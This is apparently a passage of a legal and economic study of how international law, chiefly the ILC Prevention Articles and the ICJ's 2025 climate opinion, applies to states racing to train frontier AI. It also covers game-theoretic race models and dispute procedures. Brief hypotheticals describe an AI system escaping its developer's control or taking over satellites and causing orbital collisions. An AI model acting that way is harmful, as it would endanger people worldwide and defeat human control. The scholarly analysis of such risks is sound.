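Critics reply that much progress began with people who defied their peers. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this view and notes that Bostrom and colleagues, in the original paper, concede that the historical record may not favour conformity. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. They answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that unilateral action may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. In any case,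 this history is a poor guide to worldwide disasters, because the gains from many successful gambles cannot make up for one that nobody survives.

### Risks that add up

The total danger can grow even if no government makes a mistake. Suppose each of five states has taken every appropriate measure, and its laboratories still carry a 1% risk of a worldwide disaster each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

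| States with a 1% yearly risk | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63.4% |

All five states could have met their duty of due diligence. Article 7 bases each permit on an assessment of the harm "that activity" could cause, and the International Law Commission ties the required care to the degree of risk "in the particular instance". To hold the total at 1% a year, each of the five would have to keep its own risk to about 0.2%. The Articles don't give anyone the task of setting such a total or dividing it up.

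The threshold for harm short of disaster has a similar gap. Many activities in different countries could each fall below that threshold but together make the harm likely, without any of them triggering a duty to notify. This gap matters less for a worldwide disaster, because the Articles set no minimum probability for disasters.

Accumulation also weakens each state's reason to hold back, because the more risk other states create, the less any one state can reduce the total by stopping. If State A is the only source and stops, the ten-year risk falls from 9.6% to zero. If four other states carry on, it falls only from 39.5% to 33.1%, a drop of 6.4 percentage points.

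These figures hold only if the five risks are independent. If all five laboratories relied on the same flawed safety method, they might fail in the same year or not at all, and the yearly total would be closer to 1%. If competition led the five states to cut their testing short and each one's risk doubled to 2%, the yearly total would rise to 9.6% and the ten-year total to about 64%.

Some economists combine the risks differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two AI firms choose how fast to develop while knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of that knowledge, so a second firm that trails it adds no risk. This assumption suits a danger that only the most capable system in the world could pose, but it fits accidents less well. In the Medicare breach, how the developer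 ran its model mattered as well as what the model could do, and each careless developer adds another chance of that kind of failure.

### A state that would also suffer

A government that expects to share in a disaster has a reason to prevent it, but that reason may be too weak. Suppose an AI training run would bring State A a gain of 10 and cause an expected harm of 100 worldwide, of which 5 would fall on State A. State A expects a net gain of 5, so it goes ahead, although the world as a whole expects a net loss of 90.

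Self-interest stops State A only when its share of the harm is larger than its gain. With a gain of 10 and a worldwide harm of 100, it would have to bear more than a tenth of the harm. A state bearing 5% would refuse only if the worldwide harm exceeded 200. If the harm of 100 fell in proportion to population, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would refuse a run, and the United States, with about 4%, would authorize it. If it fell in proportion to economic output, the American share would be about a quarter and both would refuse. Self-interest therefore restrains large states more than small ones, which it hardly restrains at all.

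If five such states each authorize a run, each gains 10 from its own run and bears 5 from each of the five, for a net result of −15. If all five refused, each would end up with 0. But whatever the other four do, a state improves its own result by 5 if it goes ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off when they all make it.

In a race, a state may go ahead despite a risk to itself that would stop it if it were acting alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each decide when to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual work that people can. The winner takes almost everything, and a disaster ruins both. Suppose winning is worth 10 and each player's expected loss from disaster is 50. The player that goes first ends up with −40 and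 the other with −50, so going first is better by 10. It is still better by 10 if the expected loss is 500, because both players bear that loss whoever wins.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players rationally deploy at an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as the disaster gets worse. Each of the two players counts only its own loss, which is half of what they lose together. With 191 other states also exposed, the players would leave far more of the world's loss uncounted. Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable disaster would not slow the race, because it would leave the winner's prize intact.

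The argument assumes that the rival will deploy. If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −40. Tan accepts this and says the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

### When the objector is also racing

Under the Articles, a state at risk is expected to press for better safeguards. If that state is also a competitor, two of the factors in Article 10 make this harder.

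Under Article 10(e), states consider, among other things, whether the company could carry out the activity elsewhere. This gives a state with rivals a new argument. State A can tell objecting states that if it refuses the permit, a laboratory in State B will train a similar model anyway.

The Commentary doesn't support that use of the factor, which concerns moving the activity, not what a competitor might do. But the list of factors is open, so State A could raise State B's plans as another relevant circumstance. The strength of that argument depends on how the risks combine. If they add up, State A's run raises the yearly danger by almost a full percentage point whatever State B does, and State B's plans don't excuse it. If the risk depends only on the leading system, a second run at the same level adds little, and the argument has some force as long as State B really would go ahead, though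 State B can make the same argument about State A.

Article 10(e) also has states weigh the costs of prevention against the activity's economic viability, and in a race the main burden of prevention is delay. A safeguard that takes three months might be cheap, yet it could make State A's model nearly worthless if State B released a better one in the meantime. Each state's haste then counts in favour of weaker safeguards in the other.

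Article 10(f) makes the objecting state's own standards relevant, so a government that lets its laboratories begin training after two weeks of tests can hardly demand three months of tests abroad. If State A and State B are both lax, each weakens its own complaint against the other. They are also the two governments best able to understand the danger and put pressure on each other. Countries with no frontier laboratories do not have this problem when they object, but they know less about the training runs and have less bargaining power.

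Article 10(f) weakens a racing state's objection but doesn't bar it, because the factors in Article 10 have no ranking. It also doesn't lower the duty of due diligence. The standard under Article 3 is still what a good government would do, and two careless states can both fall short of it.

Article 10(f) also gives a government some reason to raise its standards first, because it can then demand the same of its rival. The factor also covers international standards, which the International Law Commission thought especially relevant if the states concerned had no standards of their own or wished to improve them. If State A and State B agreed on a minimum period of testing, either could hold the other to it in every later consultation. But a state that tightens its rules first, without an agreement, loses time in the race and gains only a better argument for its rival to do the same.

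### Does a shared danger make restraint easier?

Other scholars think two states should find it easier to agree on restraint when both are exposed to the risk than when one is the source and the other the victim. A smelter owner has little to fear from fumes that drift over the border, whereas two states that could ruin each other and themselves both want to avoid the same disaster.

The economist Scott Barrett (1999) warned that many problems of providing things that benefit all states resemble a prisoner's dilemma, and that without a central authority the best outcome may not last. If states play the game only once, he thought they could not achieve the common good without such an authority. But governments deal with one another for decades, and a state that breaks its word one year can suffer for it the next.

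Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states from "weakest links", which depend on the states that contribute the least. Protection from a worldwide AI disaster has features of both. If the risks add up, every state's effort counts. But if one careless laboratory could cause the disaster, safety depends largely on the least careful state. When all the others have taken precautions, that state's decision determines whether their precautions succeed, and it has a strong interest in joining them.

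*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues on similar grounds that a race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state prefers to race whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it prefers to pause if it can rely on its rival to pause too. Changing the numbers can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose State A still gains 10 from a run but now bears 12 of the harm from each run, whether its own or State B's. If it pauses while State B races, it also loses 5 by falling behind. State A's results are then as follows.

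| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A pauses | 0 | −17 |
| State A races | −2 | −14 |

State A does better to make the same choice as State B, whether that is to pause or to race. Both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race by 14 points, and the obstacle is each state's doubt about the other.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this happens between two states seeking superintelligence. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly and safely. The model measures the cost of a catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which it sets at 1. For two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything, and with little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas give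 these thresholds:

- if the catastrophe costs each state less than about 1.6, both race;
- between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does;
- above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI would therefore make a pause easier to reach, as Tan also concludes about prize-sharing. When one state has a clear lead, a fourth situation can arise in which the leader prefers to pause and the other state races to catch up.

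The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. They concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. In their model, each state chooses only once.

A worse catastrophe deters the states in this model but not in Tan's because here one state can lower the risk for everyone by holding back. In the example with equal states, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race and about 12% if only one does, because the careful state sometimes wins. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters to each state's decision. In Tan's model, the danger is the same whichever player goes first, so waiting makes a player no safer.

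Fudenberg and Koh come closer to a real race, because their two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time and can see what the other is doing. When the risk of disaster is low, the only stable result of the kind they mainly study is that both race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing, in which both firms hold to the pace of safety, are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable and both firms can pace. They restrain themselves to protect their own profits, partly because each knows that the other will respond if it races ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

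Several other studies support the hopeful view. According to Tan's summary, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon find in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with what people want) exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), also for RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the loser.

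*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of computer chips that could enforce limits on AI, estimates how confident of winning a state must be before it breaks an agreement. It assumes that winning would be worth at most 1.5 times what the state has under the agreement, and that a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The state would then need about three-to-one odds in its favor. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If losing is worth nothing, the probability of winning must reach 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If winning were worth three times what the state has under the agreement, 37% would be enough.

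In these models, mutual exposure can make restraint rational, which gives two well-matched rivals an advantage that Canada and Washington State lacked. The advantage shrinks as the number of rivals grows. If each state has a 90% chance of keeping its promise to pause, independently of the others, two states will both keep it 81% of the time, but ten will all keep it only 35% of the time. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

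An agreement between rivals could also fall short of what everyone else needs. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count only their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society. Similarly, two governments that slowed down for their own sake might still accept more risk than the other 191 states would.

Secrecy also makes pacing difficult. AI companies usually have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing became harder to sustain when each firm could hide its progress for a fixed time, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. Prompt exchange of information under Article 12 would shorten that delay. But the information would go to the rival, as one of the states at risk, and a government could withhold its best laboratory's progress as a secret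 under Article 14.

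## Does leaving out the global commons leave out AI risk?

The Prevention Articles do not protect the high seas, outer space or any other area outside every state's jurisdiction, which lawyers often call the global commons. This omission mostly does not exclude a worldwide AI disaster, because such a disaster would still kill people and destroy property in particular countries. International courts have since extended the duty of prevention to the commons, but they did so to protect the environment, and it is uncertain whether the wider duty covers AI.

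### What the ILC left out

Article 2 defines transboundary harm by where it happens. If a tanker from State A spills oil in mid-ocean and some of it drifts onto State B's beaches, the damage to the beaches counts but the damage to the open sea does not. The Articles cover harm to State B's ships and platforms on the high seas because State B has jurisdiction over them. By the same reasoning, they would presumably cover harm to its satellites, but not debris that makes an orbit unusable for everyone.

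The ILC explained the omission in its later work on compensation, the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), which have the same scope as the Articles. In the commentary, the Commission reported that it had carefully considered whether to take up the commons. It found that they raised different issues, with "their own particular features", and concluded that they required separate treatment. On this point it cited the report of its 2002 session, when a working group made recommendations on the compensation topic.

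The Commission did not list those features in that passage, but the Articles' procedure suggests one. Almost every duty requires a state to deal with another government. State A notifies and consults State B, and weighs its own interests against State B's. If State A's mining company pollutes the deep seabed, the territory at risk belongs to no government, so there is no particular government to answer the notice. The Commission could have let every state answer, or given the task to an international organization, but that would have been a different procedure.

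Brunnée and Schrijver also point out that "global commons" has no fixed legal meaning. A UN commission in 1987 used it for the oceans, outer space and Antarctica, while some scholars extend the idea of a commons to the internet and software code. On that broad view, an AI system that wrecked the internet would damage a commons, but State A would have only a weak argument that the Articles therefore don't apply. Apart from some cables on the deep seabed, the equipment that makes up the internet is in some state's territory, and so are the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Governments have also consistently resisted attempts to treat resources inside their borders as common property, even forests that matter to the whole world's climate.

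### A shared danger is not a shared resource

The Articles treat a resource that states share, such as the high seas, differently from a danger that they share, such as a worldwide AI disaster. Suppose a group in State A uses an AI model to help make a contagious pathogen that kills people in every other country. Each death is harm in the territory of a state other than the state of origin, so there would be 192 cases of transboundary harm under the Articles. The definition depends on where the harm happens, so it does not matter that the pathogen crossed an ocean to get there.

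Climate change damages the atmosphere, which all states share and none owns. It also endangers each state, because the floods and droughts it causes happen in particular countries.

Let's return to the training run with a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that would cost each of the 192 other states 1,000. Suppose the disaster would also cost State A 1,000 and do 5,000 worth of damage to the oceans.

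| Where the loss falls | Loss in a disaster | Expected harm | Do the Articles count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 192 other states | 192,000 | 192 | Yes |
| State A | 1,000 | 1 | No, because State A is the state of origin |
| The oceans outside national jurisdiction | 5,000 | 5 | No, because they are part of the commons |

Excluding the global commons removes 5 of the 198 units of expected harm, about 2.5%. The figure for the oceans is invented, but researchers who worry about AI mostly fear harm to people, infrastructure and governments, all of which are in some country. The exclusion would matter more if, for example, an AI system took over satellites and caused a chain of collisions in orbit. State B could complain about its lost satellites, but the Articles would not protect it against the loss of a usable orbit.

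The Articles cover only part of what would be lost if everyone died. Under the Articles, the harm to State B would include the deaths of its people and arguably the loss of its future generations. Even the total of such losses across all 192 states would not include the end of human history or the loss of whatever humanity might have achieved together, because no state can claim these as harm in its own territory. The Articles would still apply, since a risk of killing everyone in 192 countries is already a risk of disastrous harm. But the omission could matter when State A balances the interests. The list of factors in Article 10 is open, so State B may raise humanity's survival in consultations, but the only interests the Articles require State A to take into account are those of states.

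### How the duty reached the climate system

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that states have a general duty to ensure that activities they control respect the environment of other states and of "areas beyond national control". The ILC's 2001 Articles develop only the duty toward other states.

For almost thirty years, the part about areas beyond national control stayed abstract, and Brunnée and Schrijver found little concrete state practice on it. Governments endorsed the principle in UN resolutions and treaty preambles, but they usually negotiated a separate treaty when they wanted to protect something outside their borders. In its 2021 guidelines on the atmosphere, the ILC still described the customary obligation as "somewhat unsettled" for global problems such as ozone depletion.

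The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on climate change in May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. It interpreted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which protects the marine environment inside and outside national waters, and held that many of its provisions oblige states to act on climate change. The Tribunal also said that states should judge a risk by its probability and magnitude together, and that activities which seem harmless on their own may do significant harm in combination. But it was interpreting a treaty that the United States, where companies train most of the leading AI models, has never joined.

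The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice which obligations states have in respect of climate change, and the Court answered on 23 July 2025 in *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*. The Court recorded a disagreement among participants about the duty of prevention, a rule of customary law that binds every state, whether or not it has joined a treaty. Most thought that the duty applied to the climate. Others argued that it covered only direct cross-border harm, as in the Trail smelter dispute and the Court's earlier cases, and that climate change was different because it was cumulative and global.

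The Court rejected the objection by citing its 1996 statement of a duty to respect areas beyond national control. Such a duty cannot apply only to harm that crosses from one state into another. The Court therefore held that the duty applies to "global environmental concerns", and to the climate system in particular.

All states contribute to climate change, though to very different degrees, and all are affected by it. The Court called it a "quintessentially universal risk". It accepted that the danger comes from the sum of emissions over time, not from any one activity, and that it may be difficult to identify a particular state's share of responsibility. It held that the duty still applies, and that states must assess the possible cumulative effects of activities under their control.

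This reasoning would fill a gap in the Articles if it applied to AI. In the earlier example, five states each run laboratories with a 1% yearly risk of a worldwide disaster, for a combined risk of 4.9%. Article 7 requires State A to assess only its own 1%. Under the International Court of Justice's approach, State A would also have to consider the combined risk. The Court added that a state must take more care as the probability and seriousness of the harm increase. State A would therefore have a reason to be more careful when its rivals take risks, whereas in a race those risks serve as an excuse to be less careful.

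The Court also required states to cooperate on concrete targets for reducing emissions, or on a method for working out what each state should contribute. The Articles have no such rule. If the five states had to keep their total risk at 1% a year, an equivalent duty would oblige them to negotiate in good faith over how much of it each could take. They would not have to conclude a treaty, because the Court held that states must make good-faith efforts to arrive at some form of collective action, and that treaties are a principal but not the only way to cooperate.

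Some of the Court's other requirements resemble those of the Articles. It cited the ILC's Commentary on Article 3 for the rule that richer states with developed institutions must take more care. It also thought states could reasonably assess emissions through general procedures that cover many kinds of activity, as long as they assess particularly significant projects individually. A government could similarly cover ordinary AI models with one general assessment and assess each frontier training run separately.

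Article 8 requires notice to the states that an activity puts at risk. The Court, by contrast, considered notification and consultation particularly justified when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, or when other states need the information to cooperate. For AI, an equivalent event might be a government's decision to let its laboratories abandon a testing standard that others still follow. Other governments would need to know about that decision even if no particular training run were dangerous.

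In *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Jutta Brunnée, who co-wrote the 2023 interim report, points out another change. Earlier judgments had seemed to suggest that a state that skipped an assessment or a notification did not breach the duty of prevention unless harm followed. The Court has now made clear that a state's failure to take appropriate action can be wrongful even if no harm occurs. A state has to prove harm only if it wants compensation for it. This matters for any danger that might leave nobody able to bring a claim afterwards.

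Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts treat them as strong evidence of the law. The judges adopted this opinion's formal conclusions unanimously.

### The Rabat resolution

Five weeks later, in August 2025, the Institute of International Law, a society of international lawyers, tried to state the duty towards the commons as a set of rules. Brunnée and Schrijver's interim report had been part of the preparation. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), the resolution the Institute adopted at Rabat, has seven short articles. It does not bind any state, and the Institute said it was meant both to clarify the law and to develop it.

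The Institute's definition of risk follows the ILC's but adds long-term effects. A state must assess a proposed activity when there are "plausible indications" that it may harm the environment outside national jurisdiction. If the harm could be serious or irreversible, due diligence includes precautions.

The Institute also settled whom to notify. A state that becomes aware of a risk to the commons must notify "all other States", and it may do so through an international organization. If State A's seabed mining endangered a part of the ocean that nobody owns, 192 governments would receive the notice and could ask for consultations. States owe these obligations to the international community as a whole, so any state may invoke a breach.

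The resolution fits a shared AI risk better than the 2001 Articles do, but it leaves out much of their procedure, including the six-month wait and the list of factors for balancing interests. Under the resolution, States must consult in good faith with a view to adopting appropriate preventive measures, but it doesn't provide for what happens if the consultations fail. It has no equivalent of Article 9(3), which lets State A go ahead, and no rule that stops State A.

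The resolution also leaves out outer space, because the Institute defined the areas as the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Neither the Articles nor the resolution would cover the chain of satellite collisions.

### Environmental harm and settled science

The newer sources protect more places than the Articles do, but fewer kinds of interest.

| Source | What it protects | Legal weight |
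|---|---|---|
| Prevention Articles, 2001 | People, property and the environment in other states | A draft, partly customary law |
| Law of the sea tribunal, 2024 | The marine environment, inside and outside national waters | Advisory, on a treaty |
| International Court of Justice, 2025 | The climate system and other parts of the environment | Advisory, on customary law and treaties |
| Institute of International Law, 2025 | The environment of the high seas, deep seabed and atmosphere outside national airspace | A statement by legal scholars and practitioners |

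If an AI system shut down every country's power grid, the 2001 Articles would cover the enormous harm to people and property, provided that harm counts as a physical consequence of the activity. The Rabat resolution would not, because its definition of the environment lists natural elements such as water, air, soil, animals and plants. The duty that has grown since 2001 is therefore not obviously the one that applies to AI.

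A lawyer could try to bring AI in by reading "environment" more broadly. Brunnée and Schrijver note that in 1996 the ICJ described the environment as the living space, quality of life and health of human beings, including unborn generations. A contagious pathogen threatens all of these, and it spreads through the natural world much as a pollutant does. The collapse of a payment system is harder to describe as environmental harm, and if every threat to human welfare counted, the word would no longer set any limit.

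The climate opinion clearly applies to one effect of AI, the greenhouse gases from generating electricity for data centres, because they are like any other emissions. These emissions have nothing to do with whether a model escapes its developer's control.

The strict standard that the International Court of Justice applied to climate change also depended on strong evidence. The Court called the character of the risk "indisputably established", citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments had endorsed a finding from the IPCC's first report in the preamble to the 1992 UN climate convention. No treaty contains a comparable agreement that AI systems could escape human control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not represent the views of the governments that nominated its advisers.

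Weaker evidence probably lowers the standard a state must meet, but it does not remove the duty. The Court endorsed the law of the sea tribunal's 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining, which held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The Court also held that states must actively look for the scientific information they need. For frontier AI, this would make testing one of a government's first obligations, since the best evidence about a model's dangers comes from examining it. But the Court accepted that a state without the capacity to obtain and use such information may not be at fault. State B, which hosts a data centre but has nobody able to judge a training run, might therefore be excused, though the developer's home state would be less likely to have that excuse.

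Climate and AI also differ in their international standards. The Court used climate treaties and the decisions of their governing bodies to work out what a careful state should do. Standards may also come from non-binding norms, so voluntary commitments on AI testing could eventually help define due diligence, but only if they were specific enough to tell whether a government had met them.

### The comparison with solar geoengineering

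Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, is a closer comparison for AI than greenhouse gas emissions. One government could start spraying particles into the stratosphere on its own, whereas no single country's emissions cause climate change. The example that introduced the unilateralist's curse also involved a party that could act alone. The spraying might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and if it stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise quickly. No treaty specifically governs solar geoengineering.

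Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the customary duty of prevention already limits this technology, and distinguishes three ways to read the duty. The last column of this table applies these readings to State A's training run, which her article does not discuss.

| Reading of the duty | Solar geoengineering | State A's training run |
|---|---|---|
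| It bans technologies that are incompatible with prevention | No spraying while anyone is unable to exclude harm abroad with certainty | No run until State A can rule out a disaster |
| It allows them with safeguards | Spraying only after an assessment, with caution and full disclosure | A run only after an assessment, with strict controls and notice to other states |
| It regulates only their side effects | Spraying as long as the state takes some steps to limit the damage and deals with it | A run as long as State A tries to limit the damage and deals with it |

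Sulyok rejects the reading that limits the duty to side effects. She relies on the ICJ's 2007 judgment about genocide in Bosnia, where the Court reasoned that a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something while actively taking part in it. She finds strong arguments that the duty makes deployment unlawful. When her article appeared in May 2025, no court had found a breach of the duty without material harm. The climate opinion two months later supported her view that a state can breach the duty before any damage occurs, but it did not decide whether a technology as such could be unlawful.

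The argument for a ban is weaker for frontier AI. Critics of solar geoengineering expect it to harm some regions even if it goes as planned, because changing the amount of sunlight changes the weather. A training run that goes as planned need not harm anyone, and the danger is that it goes wrong. A rule that forbade every activity until its operator could exclude disaster would also forbid many of the chemical and nuclear plants that the ILC meant to regulate. The Prevention Articles are closer to the reading that calls for safeguards, because they require authorization, assessment and notice before any harm happens.

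International law also addresses geoengineering more directly than AI. Geoengineering acts on the atmosphere, which is part of the environment, and the ILC's 2021 guidelines cover large-scale changes to the atmosphere. Under the guidelines, governments should carry out such projects with "prudence and caution", disclose them fully and assess their effects. The ILC has adopted no similar guidelines for AI.

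Sulyok's argument about treaties applies better to AI. A treaty cannot impose obligations on states that have not consented to it, so if the countries able to spray particles agreed among themselves that the harm was acceptable, other states would not have to put up with it. Likewise, the United States and China could agree to tolerate each other's training runs, but each would still have its duties to the other 191 states. The two also could not easily create a customary exception for frontier AI, because a new custom needs the practice of the states whose interests it specially affects, and Sulyok argues that these include the states that suffer the harm.

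### Can the duty extend beyond the environment?

Sulyok also argues that the duty was never limited to the environment. She traces it to the principle that states should not use their territory in ways that injure others, and cites the ICJ's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. In that case, mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and the Court held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

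That principle would suit a case in which State A knew that a company's agents were breaking into State B's hospitals and did nothing. It suits an accident less well because, before a training run starts, State A may know there is a small chance of losing control, but not that any harmful act will occur. The Prevention Articles are more useful here because they apply to risks that a state knew or should have known about.

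The ILC is now working on this question. It put due diligence on its long-term programme in 2024 and began work on it in 2025, with Penelope Ridings of New Zealand as Special Rapporteur (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2025). The topic extends beyond environmental law, according to *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session* (2026), an ILC member's account. The proposal describes due diligence as a standard of care for activities that harm "the rights and interests of other States", and the ILC wants to identify elements common to different fields.

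In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings described two readings of the ICJ's climate opinion. The court may have opened the way to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or it may have treated due diligence only as a standard of conduct that accompanies some other obligation. The general duty would cover power grids and hospitals as easily as rivers. On the narrower reading, due diligence determines how careful State A must be, but another rule has to establish what it must prevent. The legal position on AI would then stay as it is now, and a state harmed by AI would need to find a separate obligation that State A had broken.

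The Court's reasoning seems to favour the narrower view. It took part of its account of due diligence from the Bosnia judgment, which shows that the standard applies outside environmental law. But the duty in Bosnia, to prevent genocide, came from a treaty. In the climate opinion, the duty was to prevent environmental harm, and the Court's finding of a customary duty to cooperate also covered only environmental protection.

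The ILC will probably not settle the matter soon. The work that produced the Prevention Articles lasted from 1978 to 2001, and the UN's shortage of money cut the ILC's 2025 session from twelve weeks to five. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal, 2026) dates Ridings's first report to 4 March 2026, while UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* dates it to April. The report reviews the history of the concept, the ILC's earlier work and the questions still to examine. Members debated it in July. The ILC's guide to the topic listed no reports from its Drafting Committee, which prepares the wording of its texts, so there are no draft rules yet to apply to AI.

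### Precaution and the right to life

Human rights law may offer a more direct route to a duty to reduce AI risk. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law that applies to public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Together, these would require states to regulate AI before scientists agree on the danger.

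The argument does not depend on agreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues separate risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists consider possible but cannot quantify, and alleged risks whose existence scientists dispute, and they place extinction from AI in the last group. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of responding AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that concern is widespread, but it is not evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. Druzin has signed a public statement calling for action on extinction risk, so he is not a neutral observer.

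Precaution may be too open-ended to support a definite duty. Opponents of a California safety bill described the threats it addressed as speculative fiction and warned that regulation would delay the benefits of AI. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally that strict precaution can forbid both action and inaction, because each has dangers. If a model might help find new medicines, for example, stopping its development could also lead to deaths. The usual wording of the principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, partly meets this criticism because it calls only for "cost-effective measures". A government could comply by requiring tests and emergency plans without prohibiting the model's training.

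The International Court of Justice gave precaution a smaller role than Druzin and colleagues do, treating it as a guide to how much care the duty of prevention requires. The Court did not describe it as a separate source of obligations. Their argument can still hold, because the right to life imposes its own obligations and precaution could determine what those require. The Court also accepted that climate change may impair the right to life, so a government's failure to control a large, diffuse danger can raise human rights questions.

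The right to life protects people the Articles don't cover. State A's duties under the Articles concern harm in other states, while its human rights obligations apply first to its own population, who would also die in a worldwide disaster. If State A's courts enforce the right, a resident could challenge the government's failure to regulate a laboratory without having to show a danger to anyone abroad.

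Whether State A owes the same duty to people in State B is less clear. The ICJ held that the territorial reach of human rights treaties depends on the terms of each treaty. Many protect people within a state's territory or jurisdiction, and people in State B are not normally within State A's. State B must protect their lives itself, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in State A or withdraw the laboratory's permit. It could strengthen its own hospitals and computer networks. It could also ask State A to regulate, but it could already do that under the Prevention Articles.

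## Who could complain, and what would they gain?

Suppose State A authorizes its training run despite objections from forty states, and State B, one of the forty, believes that State A never assessed the danger properly. State B could use the dispute procedure in the Prevention Articles or bring a claim under the general law of state responsibility. Either route might establish that State A was careless, but neither is likely to stop the run in time.

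### What Article 19 offers

State A can refuse mediation, arbitration, a court and any other method State B proposes. After six months, however, State B can insist on the fact-finding commission, and State A cannot block it by refusing to nominate a member. If State A has named nobody within three months of the request, State B can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one person to serve as the whole commission.

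State B might therefore wait nine months before anyone starts work. Article 19 sets no deadline for the commission's report and does not require State A to pause the run in the meantime.

One advantage of fact-finding in a dispute about AI is that State B could learn far more from an independent visit to the company than it did from State A's notice. The International Law Commission thought that states often quarrel because they don't properly understand the facts, and noted that fact-finding commissions can usually hold hearings, examine witnesses and visit sites. But Article 19 does not spell out these powers. Under the Watercourses Convention, the model for this procedure, the parties must give a commission the information it needs and let it inspect their facilities. The Prevention Articles have no such clause, and State A could invoke its right to protect secrets under Article 14.

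In the ILC's view, findings that involve no evaluation generally can't be disputed further. A commission could settle, for example, that the company tested its previous model for two weeks. But whether two weeks was enough is an evaluation, so State A would only have to consider the commission's opinion in good faith. State B would gain a credible record that it could show to other governments or to a court.

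### A breach and a court

State A can refuse even this procedure, because the Articles are not a treaty. State B would then have to show that State A broke a rule that already binds it, and find a court with jurisdiction over State A.

State B doesn't need to prove that the company acted on State A's behalf, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies, as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) explained in its climate opinion. The court gave failure to regulate emissions and failure to assess environmental impact as examples of breaches of customary law. For AI, similar failures would be the easiest to prove, because State B can read State A's laws and point out that they require no permit or assessment, even though it can't see inside the data centre. State B's difficulty is that the customary duty may not extend beyond the environment.

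Judges may cite the Articles even though they do not bind states, so the Articles could still help State B's case. At the General Assembly's request, the United Nations has compiled decisions of international courts and tribunals that refer to the Articles. Article 18 also leaves State B free to rely on any other treaty or customary rule that State A has broken.

Jurisdiction is probably the greater obstacle. The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its authority, either in advance or for the particular case. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration accepting it. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. A treaty on another subject might let State B sue, but only for a breach of that treaty.

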